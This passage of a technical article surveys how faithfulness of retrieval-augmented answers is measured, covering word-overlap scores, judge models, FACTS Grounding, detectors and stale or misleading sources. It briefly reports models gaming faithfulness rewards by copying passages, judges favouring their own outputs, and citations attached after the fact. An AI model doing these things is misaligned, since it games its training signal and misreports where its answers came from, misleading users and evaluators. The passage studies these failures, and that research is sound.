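That is useful for ranking responses but poor for judging a single one. With a well-chosen cut-off, a detector of this quality might catch 80% of the unfaithful responses while wrongly flagging 20% of the faithful ones. On the 544 responses, it would flag 64 of the 80 unfaithful ones and 93 of the 464 faithful ones. If an operator automatically blocked every flagged response, nearly 60% of the blocked responses would be faithful.

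Averaging over thousands of responses removes much of this error if it is random, but does not help if one model's style lowers its score on every response.

### How far the scores compare models

Adlakha and colleagues went on to score the models on all 13,529 questions, which would have been expensive with GPT-4. These are the average K-Precision scores with gold passages:

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TopiOCQA |
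|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 86.4 |
| Alpaca | 69.4 | 87.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 81.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2 | 69.4 | 75.8 | 65.4 |

They interpret the difference between Flan-T5 and the others as a trade-off, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are more often correct but less faithful. That probably explains some of the difference, since longer responses contain more claims, and the Mullingar remark came from GPT-3.5.

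The 28.5-point gap between Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions doesn't measure the difference in unsupported content. Across the whole table, about 23% of the response words are missing from the passages, but human annotators found something unsupported in fewer than 15% of responses, and most of those were partly supported. Many of the missing words must be harmless, such as pronouns, synonyms and the phrases that turn an answer into a sentence. Flan-T5 avoids these by writing little. Its exact-match score of 41.2 shows that it often gave only the reference answer, whereas GPT-3.5 almost never did.

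The scores with retrieved passages also suggest that K-Precision depends on wording. When GPT-3.5 had eight retrieved passages for each Natural Questions query instead of one gold passage, its K-Precision rose from 65.5 to 81.5, although most of those sets lacked the gold passage. Worse evidence probably didn't make the model more faithful. Eight passages contain many more words, so a response is more likely to match some of them by chance. Flan-T5's score, already near the maximum, rose by less than three points, and the gap between the two models shrank to 15 points. This evidence is limited, because the models wrote new responses to the new passages, and on HotpotQA only Llama-2's score changed much.

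The paper doesn't report the human verdicts separately for each model. Without them, it is reasonable to believe that Flan-T5 was the most faithful of the four models, but not that GPT-3.5 was less faithful by a margin close to the one in the table.

### How word overlap goes wrong

The pencil question from earlier shows the worst failure. According to the passage, the pencil "never contained the element lead". The invented response "the pencil contained lead" says the opposite, but all four of its words occur in the passage, so its K-Precision is 100%. K-Precision ignores word order as well as negation. With the two *Parasite* sentences as the supplied text, it gives these scores:

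| Response | Supported | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bong Joon-ho was directed by Parasite | No | 6/6 = 100% |
| Bong Joon-ho was born in 1959 | No | 5/6 = 83% |
| He was born in 1969 | Yes | 4/5 = 80% |
| His birth year is 1969 | Yes | 1/5 = 20% |

In K-Precision, a wrong year counts as one unmatched word, the same as a harmless pronoun, so in a longer response it would hardly change the score. K-Precision therefore misses the kind of error that annotators found in partly supported responses, where most of the text follows the passage but one detail does not.

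Abstentions cause a different problem for word-overlap scores. Counting "I don't know" as faithful raised GPT-3.5's score when the instruction permitted abstention, but Llama-2's fell from an average of 81.5 to 71.5 across the three question sets. The researchers read Llama-2's responses and found that it often explained why it was not answering, in words that the passages didn't contain. These explanations scored worse than a bare refusal, although a user would probably prefer them.

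Overlap measures can penalize abstention even when they compare word vectors instead of exact words. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a measure that compares the meanings of words in the response and the source. Google's Gemma models scored low on it because they tended to abstain, while GPT-4, used as a judge, rated them higher. *MTRAG* (2025), IBM's test of RAG conversations, avoids this problem by checking for abstention first. An abstention scores 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable, and the overlap measure applies only to actual answers.

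The easiest way to get a perfect K-Precision score is to copy the passage. If the passage contains the reference answer, copying also gives full recall, although the reader still has to find the answer. Adlakha and colleagues reply that a model that always copied would fail their test with irrelevant passages. That is true, but a model that copied when the passage looked relevant and abstained when it didn't would do well on all three measures.

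Copying matters more when developers train models to raise a faithfulness score. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models exploit such rewards by copying, and that common defences only shift the problem. It also cites earlier work on AI search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful. By contrast, *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports that models that copied more hallucinated less on RAGTruth, and the researchers deliberately trained a model to copy. That comparison involves only six models. The two papers needn't conflict, since copying probably reduces unsupported claims while making answers somewhat less useful.

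### Where overlap measures are still in use

Word overlap remains common even though judge models have spread quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Judge models appeared in 46% of the 2025 papers, up from less than 1% before 2023, but researchers mostly used them alongside older overlap scores. Work on question answering still relied heavily on string matching. One reason is that many datasets have a single reference answer, and comparing words with it is fast and gives the same result every time.

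Word overlap is mostly used to measure correctness. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) measures word F1 against the reference answer and uses a judge model to assess faithfulness. According to *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), the main measures in LongEval, a 2026 competition that includes answering scientific questions, are ROUGE and BERTScore. BERTScore matches words by the similarity of their vectors. These scores can miss large differences between systems. Two systems described in *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) tied on ROUGE-L at 0.157, though one covered 36.7% of the key facts and the other 28.8%.

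Word overlap can still match human scores better than a judge poorly suited to the task. In *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, word F1 correlated with human scores at 0.61, compared with 0.07 for a general faithfulness judge. A judge with instructions written for legal answers reached 0.85.

IBM's tests use a vector-based version of K-Precision, which *MTRAG* combines with vector-based recall and ROUGE-L into a single score. *MTRAG* reports that this version of K-Precision tracks human ratings of faithfulness well. That is a little surprising, because the closest equivalent in Adlakha and colleagues' study had a correlation of only 0.231, less than half that of plain K-Precision. Kulkarni and colleagues found that a similar measure did well on some datasets and worse than chance on others, so a good result on one kind of text may not hold for another.

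*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) kept the combined overlap score alongside two judge-based scores for newer models, and IBM's 2026 competition, *MTRAGEval*, ranks answers by the harmonic mean of all three. The overlap score has a large effect on that mean. On the original test, GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.73 from the judges but 0.46 on overlap, which lowers its mean from 0.71 to 0.60. The reference answers scored 0.88 on overlap, largely because two of the score's three parts compare each answer with itself. Human evaluators of a smaller sample gave the reference answers 3.8 out of 4 and GPT-4o 3.6, a far narrower gap.

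Researchers also use word overlap to measure copying directly. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) counts how many ten-token sequences a model repeats from a long prompt while it reasons. For all seven models shown, including Claude Opus 4.5, responses with more copying were less accurate. This doesn't prove that copying caused the errors, since harder problems could lead a model both to copy more and to answer incorrectly.

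## Entailment models and language-model judges

Word overlap gives "the pencil contained lead" a perfect score because it ignores meaning. Entailment models and judge models are meant to test meaning. An entailment model estimates whether the passages support a sentence, while a judge model reads the passages and the response and writes a verdict. Both take more compute than counting words, and in 2023 the gain was small, since GPT-4 as a judge only narrowly outperformed K-Precision. Judges have improved since, but tests against human labels show that they still pass many responses with unsupported content.

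### The standard for human judges

In 2023, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed a rule, called Attributable to Identified Sources, that people checking responses by hand can use to decide what counts as supported. A statement meets the rule if someone who has read the source would accept "According to this source, [statement]," whether or not the source is correct. If a passage gives 1969 as Bong Joon-ho's birth year but never mentions Daegu, a reader would accept "According to this passage, Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969" but not "According to this passage, he comes from Daegu," even though he does come from there.

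*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this standard to define a fully grounded response. The automatic methods below are meant to reproduce the same judgement cheaply.

### One response, several scores

Suppose the prompt contains the two *Parasite* passages, "Parasite was directed by Bong Joon-ho" and "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969". The question is when the film's director was born, and a model replies:

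> The director of Parasite was born in 1969. He is Bong Joon-ho, who comes from Daegu.

To score this response with an entailment model, the software

1. splits the response into sentences,
2. pairs each sentence with the passages,
3. has the model estimate the probability that the passages entail the sentence,
4. counts the sentence as supported if the probability is above a cut-off.

The two passages together entail the first sentence. They don't entail the second, because neither mentions Daegu, so one of the two sentences is supported. But many entailment models accept only short texts, so the software may test each sentence against one passage at a time. The first sentence then fails too, because one passage lacks the year and the other lacks the film, and the score drops to zero.

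Claim-based methods check a response one claim at a time. The best-known example is RAGAS, a framework for evaluating RAG systems. As described in *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024), a language model splits the response into separate claims, and a judge model checks each one against the passages. The faithfulness score is the share of claims that pass.

| Claim | Supported |
|---|---|
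| The director of *Parasite* was born in 1969 | Yes |
| The director of *Parasite* is Bong Joon-ho | Yes |
| Bong Joon-ho comes from Daegu | No |

This response scores 2/3, or 67%. The method gives credit for the supported half of the second sentence and identifies the unsupported claim, but the score depends on how finely the model divides the response into claims. If the model also listed "*Parasite* has a director", the same response would score 75%. Padding a response with supported claims also raises its score, so one with nine harmless supported claims and one invented drug dose scores 90%.

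A second RAGAS score, answer relevancy, measures whether the response addresses the question. A language model writes several questions that the response would answer, and the score is their average similarity to the real question. DeepEval, a rival framework, instead uses the share of the response's claims that are relevant to the question.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard from Google, fails a response if even one claim is unsupported, so the reply above would fail because it mentions Daegu.

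Jacovi and colleagues hired people to write 1,719 requests about documents from fields such as finance, medicine and law. They kept half of the requests private so that developers couldn't train on them. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest are 32,000. Each prompt includes an instruction to answer only from the document, and most requests call for a long response, such as a summary.

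Three judge models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked every response in the original version. A model's score from each judge was the share of its responses that the judge passed, and the three scores were averaged.

A model could do well on such a test by being vague. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response mentions only "challenges". Everything in that response is supported, but it doesn't help the user. The same three judges therefore also decided whether each response addressed the request, and a response counted as a failure if all three rejected it. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

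The filter probably let through many bad responses. The published error rates on 450 labelled examples suggest that each judge alone missed 63% to 81% of the responses that people had marked as not addressing the request. Requiring all three judges to agree would catch even fewer. Jacovi and colleagues chose that rule because they wanted the benchmark to measure grounding and the filter to remove only the worst responses.

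### How often these judges are wrong

Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompt for each judge by comparing seven prompts on about 400 responses with human labels. The published rates imply that people had marked 62 of these responses as unsupported. The table shows the chosen prompts and a simpler one that instructs GPT-4o to give a single verdict on the whole response.

| Judge | Unsupported responses passed | Supported responses failed | Accuracy |
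|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single verdict | 93.5% | 1.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o, chosen prompt | 32.3% | 17.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chosen prompt | 45.2% | 11.3% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, chosen prompt | 56.5% | 5.2% | 86.9% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4o caught 4 of the 62 unsupported responses. Its accuracy was 84.7%, the same as it would have been if it had labeled every response as supported, because about 85% of the responses were supported. Reporting only a judge's accuracy can hide this kind of failure, so Jacovi and colleagues chose prompts by macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported responses equal weight. The chosen prompts scored about 70 out of 100.

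The prompt chosen for GPT-4o and Gemini has the judge label each sentence of the response as supported, unsupported, contradictory or in need of no evidence (as with a greeting), and quote the text that supports or contradicts it. This prompt cut by about two thirds the share of unsupported responses that GPT-4o passed. A version with a second check cut that share further, to 17.7%, but with it GPT-4o also failed 39.2% of the supported responses.

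Google released a second version in December 2025. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the same requests but replaced the three judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the prompt. They tested candidate judges on 320 new responses with human labels. The new judges reached a macro-F1 of about 65 on this set, compared with 53 to 60 for the old ones with the original prompt.

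That is an improvement, but the new judges still make many mistakes. Their published precision and recall imply the following counts:

| Judge | Unsupported responses passed | Supported responses failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

Both judges were less accurate overall than a program that passes everything, which would be right 79% of the time. Some disagreements may come from errors in the human labels or from borderline judgments about what a document implies.

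### What the current scores mean

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced the new version as one of four tests, the others covering images, web search and questions answered from memory. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine-learning competitions, holds the private questions and runs the models. These are some of the first grounding scores:

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
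| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. All of these models now have successors.

On the labelled sample, the two judges passed an average of 78% of the supported responses. If they made mistakes at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model that never added anything unsupported would score only about 78%. The leaders may therefore be close to the highest score possible with these judges, and GPT-5.2's 76% does not mean that a quarter of its responses contained something unsupported.

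The judges' error rates probably vary with the model being judged, though. The judges passed 42% of the unsupported responses in the sample, so even a model with no supported responses should score about 42%, yet o4-mini and o3 scored lower. Either the judges are better at catching these models' errors, or many of the responses failed because they didn't address the request. In either case, a single correction can't convert every model's leaderboard score into a rate of unsupported responses.

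Scores from the two versions are not comparable either. The best model in the original version scored 83.6%, but that version used different judges. The rankings are more informative than the percentages, although Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which ranked second and third, were also judges.

### Tests of particular faults

An overall error rate doesn't show which faults a judge misses. To find out, Muller and colleagues wrote 144 small tests, like the ones programmers write for separate parts of a program. They made 16 versions of each of nine questions, slightly changing the passages or the response. In one version, the passages contain absurd information and the response repeats it. A judge should give that response full marks for faithfulness, just as it should accept Mars as the site of the Olympics if the document places them there. A judge that marks the response down is using its own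 knowledge instead of the passages.

The tests cover seven faults. By the researchers' count, RAGAS measures only two of them, irrelevant information and unsupported claims. The other five are

- answering when the passages contain no answer,
- declining when they do,
- leaving out relevant information,
- adding unrelated information after a correct refusal,
- giving a wrong citation or none.

To test RAGAS and DeepEval, three annotators estimated the share of supported claims and the share of relevant claims in each response. A framework passed a test if its score was within 0.2 of their average. This margin was generous, since the annotators never differed by more than 0.125. Both frameworks used GPT-4 as the judge and failed many of the tests.

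Earlier research found that RAGAS scores correlate with human ratings. Both findings can be true, because a judge can rank responses correctly and still score the bad ones far too high. For example, if people give good responses 1.0 and bad ones 0.2, and a judge gives them 0.9 and 0.6, the judge ranks every pair correctly, but a system that accepts anything above 0.5 would accept all the bad responses. Muller and colleagues found a similar problem with open judge models, which agreed closely with GPT-4 overall but still missed some of the faults.

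RAGAS and DeepEval also gave quite different results, although they define faithfulness in much the same way. Muller and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording of the two frameworks' prompts. These frameworks also call a language model several times in sequence, so if the first call leaves out a claim, no later call will check it.

There are only 144 tests, and they concentrate on edge cases, so they are more useful for finding a judge's weaknesses than for predicting how often it will fail on ordinary responses.

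### Judges that prefer an answer to a refusal

ContextualJudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses to the same question and passages. It has 2,000 pairs. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed, and has to choose the better response both times, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, in *RAGferee*, report these scores among others:

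| Judge | Should prefer an answer | Should prefer a refusal | Should prefer the faithful answer | Should prefer the faithful summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 96.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% | 52.0% | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.6% | 48.0% | 58.0% | 48.4% |

When the passages contained the answer, o1 almost always preferred the response that gave it. When they didn't, it consistently preferred the refusal in less than half of cases, so it often failed to identify when a model should have abstained. The judges tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones may do better.

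Reward models, which developers use to score responses during training, can be much worse. They score each response separately, so random guessing would favor the better response in a pair 50% of the time. One widely used reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork, gave the refusal the higher score in only 8.0% of the pairs where refusing was right. Coman and colleagues suggest that the training data for such models contain few examples of good refusals. A developer who trained a RAG system with this reward model would probably teach it to answer regardless of what the passages contain.

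This fault can be fixed by training. Coman and colleagues trained reward models on 4,000 pairs of responses to questions with retrieved documents. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents didn't contain the answer. The 12-billion-parameter model preferred the refusal in 82.8% of the cases where it should have. Leaving the documents out of the training data lowered that model's overall accuracy from 74.5% to 54.8%, so most of the benefit came from learning to compare responses with documents.

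### Self-preference and panels of judges

Judges also tend to favour their own output. In the original FACTS test, models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

The quality checks for *RefusalBench* show a larger bias. Each of the four models that wrote the test cases also checked all of them against seven criteria, such as whether an alteration made the question unanswerable as intended. Muhamed and colleagues found that on the single-passage set, models passed 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of the others'. For one model, the gap was 25.8 points. But Claude 4 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with a pass rate of 75.7% for its own items and 97.3% in the cross-model comparison, so a fixed correction for self-preference would make some scores worse.

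The models also disagreed about which items were bad. Muhamed and colleagues measured agreement with κ (kappa), which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The lowest value for a pair of models was 0.061. A κ this low can occur even when judges agree on most items, because κ depends on how often they say yes. If two judges each passed 90% of items, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a κ of 0.061 would mean that they agreed on 83%. They would agree this often because both passed nearly everything, but they would mostly reject different items.

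A panel of judges can help, depending on how the benchmark combines their verdicts. FACTS averages the judges' scores, so with three judges, a 3-point advantage from one adds only 1 point to the average. But averaging doesn't correct for leniency, because each unsupported response that a judge passes still raises the average.

Requiring unanimous approval, as *RefusalBench* does, removes more bad items but also loses good ones. The same trade-off would apply to the current FACTS judges. If their errors were independent, requiring both to pass a response would cut the share of unsupported responses that pass from 42% to about 17%, but it would also cut the share of supported responses that pass from 78% to about 61%.

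Panel members' errors are unlikely to be independent, because models learn from similar data and find the same cases hard. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a panel can't catch a mistake that all its members make. The human expert checked samples of panel-approved items from *RefusalBench*'s two test sets and rejected about 7% and 12% of them. The members of a more varied panel should share fewer errors, but measuring how many remain requires human labels.

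### Cheaper checks and the RAGTruth corpus

Running a large judge on every sentence takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for signals that take less. They often test these signals on RAGTruth, a dataset of 17,790 responses from six models in which annotators marked the unsupported words. The annotators also labeled whether each error contradicts the passages or adds information they lack, and whether it is obvious or subtle. In the question-answering part, 29.6% of responses contain at least one marked error, with rates ranging from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

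The simplest signal is similarity of meaning. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned each passage and each sentence of the response into a vector and linked the pairs that were similar enough. A response with unsupported content should have more unlinked sentences. But the share of linked sentences identified these responses only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.589 compared with 0.5. One unsupported GPT-4 response about cleaning under laptop keys got a perfect score because its wording closely followed the passages.

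Shen also reports that for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, unsupported responses had higher combined similarity scores than supported ones, the opposite of what a useful detector would show. If the test set had the same error rates as the whole collection, it contained only about six unsupported responses from GPT-4 and eleven from GPT-3.5, so these reversals could easily be due to chance. The low overall AUC is better evidence against using similarity as a detector.

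### Comparing probabilities with and without the passages

Another approach tests whether a sentence depends on the passages. A language model computes the probability of each token in the finished response twice, once with the passages in the prompt and once without. If removing the passages makes a sentence much less likely, the sentence probably came from them.

Let $a_i$ be the probability of a sentence's $i$-th token with the passages in the prompt, and $b_i$ its probability without them. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is the average log ratio of the two:

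$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

Both times, the model also sees the question and the earlier part of the response. A low gap is a warning sign.

Suppose the scoring model gives "1969" a probability of 0.9 with the *Parasite* passages and 0.1 without them, so that the token contributes log 9, or about 2.2. If "Daegu" has a probability of 0.3 both times, it contributes nothing, and the software would flag it. But if the scoring model learned Bong's birth year in training, "1969" might have a probability of 0.8 without the passages. Its contribution would then fall to about 0.12, and a supported claim would look unsupported.

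Researchers had used this comparison to score whole responses. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) applied it to single sentences and compared it with trained checkers and a judge model on the same texts. The texts were 600 responses from RAGTruth, 884 meeting summaries from TofuEval, and 598 short answers from RAGBench. Bouke split the passages for each response into five chunks. The table gives the AUC for telling unsupported sentences from supported ones.

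| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, one chunk at a time | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore, a trained checker | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck, a trained checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Judge model with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| Probability gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap with other signals and a trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |

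The judge was best on all three sets. The probability gap beat the ordinary entailment model on RAGTruth but not on the other two. Every method performed poorly on the short answers, though Bouke had to shorten the passages in about a quarter of those cases, which may have removed some of the evidence.

MiniCheck's AUC on RAGTruth was 0.792 when it read the passages separately and 0.831 when it read them together. One would expect this difference if some sentences, like the first one about *Parasite*'s director, draw on more than one passage.

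Scoring single sentences worked better than scoring whole responses. When each sentence received the average gap of its response, the AUC on RAGTruth fell from 0.745 to 0.690. One invented sentence in a long summary barely changes the average, and the lowest sentence gap was also better for detecting whether a response contained any error, with an AUC of 0.814 compared with 0.736 for the average.

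The main argument for the method is that it needs little computation. Its lightest version, with a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, uses about a forty-seventh of the judge's computation and still reaches 0.717 on RAGTruth. But MiniCheck is far more accurate and uses only about 1.7 times as much computation as that version, so a developer who can run MiniCheck has little reason to use the probability gap instead. Adding Bouke's signals to the judge, or to MiniCheck with all the chunks, improved neither on RAGTruth. The gap could still be useful for material unlike what the checkers were trained on, but Bouke tested it only on English texts from these three sets.

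Unlike ReDeEP, the method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the response, so it can check the output of a closed commercial system. It can also show a reader the evidence for a sentence by removing one chunk at a time and returning the one whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. For 120 supported sentences, three annotators judged that this chunk fully supported the sentence in 58% of cases and at least partly supported it in 82.5%.

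This part of the method can fail when retrieval returns the same fact twice. If two chunks give Bong's birth year, removing either one leaves the other, so the probability of "1969" hardly changes. Removing all the passages avoids that problem but not the opposite one, where an invented sentence becomes less likely without the passages merely because it shares their topic.

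## What a faithfulness score leaves out

A faithfulness score compares a response only with the supplied passages. Even if the judge never misreads a passage, a response can get full marks when the passages are out of date, false or irrelevant to the question. It can also get full marks when it omits an important fact, or when the model answered from memory and happened to agree with a passage.

### Full marks for a wrong answer

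Suppose someone asks a legal research tool in 2026 whether American courts have to defer to a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The search returns a passage from 2020:

> Under the Chevron doctrine, courts defer to a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law.

The model replies that courts defer to a federal agency's reasonable interpretation under the Chevron doctrine. This is wrong, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. The answer still passes a judge model and has a K-Precision of 100%, because it follows from the passage and uses only its words. The context is even sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition.

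In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals like this one in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They gave models one outdated document and counted how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one. With GPT-5.5, this happened to 74 of 83 medical answers. Llama lost 30% of its right answers when the prompt included the document, and 66% when the prompt also told it to follow the document. An instruction meant to make a model more faithful can therefore make it lose more right answers to outdated documents.

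Ahmed and colleagues tested models on 50 old recommendations, asking about each one twice, once with a date when it was still valid and once with a later date. The models changed their answers only modestly. But when the prompt included the date a recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched its answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. A working system can supply that date only if someone has recorded it for each document.

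Outdated passages can lower performance even when the search also retrieves current ones. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on facts that had changed between versions of Wikipedia. The prompts dated every document and told the model to prefer the newest information, but adding outdated passages to current ones still lowered performance by at least 20%. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends that evaluators record separately whether the search found the current fact, whether it also found the old one, and which one the model used.

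### GaRAGe and relevance-aware factuality

Passages can also be true and current but beside the point. Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *GaRAGe*, a test from Amazon, measured how often models build answers on such passages. The test has 2,366 questions and 35,351 passages, from the web and from collections such as company filings and Enron's emails. Professional annotators labelled every passage:

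| Label | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Answers the question | 31.2% |
| Related information that could fill out an answer | 26.4% |
| Outdated | 7.8% |
| Of unknown age | 8.0% |
| Irrelevant | 26.6% |

They also used the relevant passages to write a long answer to each question. For 427 questions, the passages were too poor to support an answer, so the right response was to decline. One of these questions was how recent findings on malaria outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo affect global health strategies. The search returned a two-year-old passage about the World Health Organization updating its advice on preventing malaria. Qwen2.5 32B replied that the Congolese findings had prompted the update. A good judge would presumably reject that link. But if the model had only described the update, the passage would have supported every sentence of a reply that didn't answer the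 question.

To detect this, the researchers check each response against all the passages and then against the relevant ones alone. Let $E_i$ be 1 if response $i$ addresses the request without major problems, and 0 otherwise. Let $S_i(P)$ be 1 if the passages $P$ support every sentence that needs support. If $P_i$ is the full set of passages and $R_i$ the relevant ones, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{Factuality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i E_i\,S_i(P_i) \qquad \text{Relevance-aware factuality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i E_i\,S_i(R_i)$$

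With a perfect judge, the second score can never exceed the first. The gap between them is the share of responses that look good on the ordinary test but need an irrelevant passage for at least one sentence. These are the scores for six of the 11 models, with GPT-4o as judge:

| Model | Factuality | Relevance-aware factuality | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.5% | 59.4% | 11.1 |
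| Nova Pro | 66.6% | 60.7% | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.7% | 48.9% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 61.0% | 52.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 52.9% | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.4% | 36.9% | 11.5 |

About a quarter of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet responses that passed the ordinary test failed the relevance-aware one, and the model dropped from third place to sixth. Amazon's own Nova Pro scored highest, at 60.7%. It scored 75.3% when more than two thirds of the passages were relevant and 43.9% when fewer than a third were.

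Models were even worse at declining to answer. They were instructed to report when the search results were insufficient, but the best model, GPT-4o, did so for only 31.1% of the 427 questions with insufficient results. No model declined more than 3.3% of the questions it could have answered. If the factuality averages include those 427 questions, part of each gap comes from failing to decline.

One harmless sentence of background from an irrelevant passage is enough to fail a response, so a relevance-aware score of 60% does not mean that 40% of responses misled anyone. Annotators may also disagree about what is relevant. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

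### False and misleading sources

A passage can be relevant and still mislead. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGuard, a dataset of 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, each with a true-or-false verdict from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents from Reddit. Eight models had to judge the claims, and their prompts included a warning that the documents might be unrelated or wrong. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

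| Model | No documents | Five retrieved documents | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 58.9% | 26.9% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

All eight models did worse with retrieval than without it. The last column partly reflects how the researchers chose the documents. They had GPT-4 judge each claim from a single document, and labelled the document misleading if GPT-4 got the verdict wrong. Other models trained on similar data will naturally struggle with these documents. The results with ordinary retrieval are a fairer guide, with losses of 0.5 to 12.2 points.

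A perfect faithfulness judge would catch some of these errors. For example, if a Reddit post only expresses doubt about a claim and the model treats that opinion as disproof, the judge would reject the verdict because the post doesn't support it. But the judge would accept any verdict that follows from a false post. RAGuard's labels don't show how common each case is.

### Omissions

Most faithfulness scores work like precision, the share of a response's claims that the supplied documents support. They don't measure recall, the share of the important facts that the response includes. For example, a leaflet might say that adults may take up to four tablets a day and that people with liver disease must not take the drug. A response that gives only the first fact is completely faithful but dangerous for a reader with liver disease.

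*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) classifies mistakes in answers about research papers and describes omissions that left a response plausible but unusable.

Telling a judge to look for omissions doesn't work well. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of notes on medical consultations, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy the lower score, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, which leaves no text for the judge to examine.

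Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of those without. In RAG, most of what the passages contain may be irrelevant to the question, so someone also has to decide which facts an answer needs. GaRAGe's human-written answers indicate this indirectly. The judge compares each response with one of them when deciding whether the response addresses the request, but only a major problem counts as a failure.

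### Citations added after the fact

Many systems attach a citation to each claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. This is a different property from the faithfulness of a response. Suppose a model states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. If the model answered from memory and then found a document to match, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls "post-rationalized".

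One experiment tested Cohere's Command R+ by copying a few words from its answer onto the end of another document and asking the question again. The model cited the altered document for the same statement in 12% of cases when the document was random. The rate was 57% when the model had judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else. These results show that the model can cite a document because its words match the answer, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have read the fact in the right document and then cited the wrong one.

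In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited his biography. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead. Copied words moved 9.1% to 14.8% of citations on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set using web pages.

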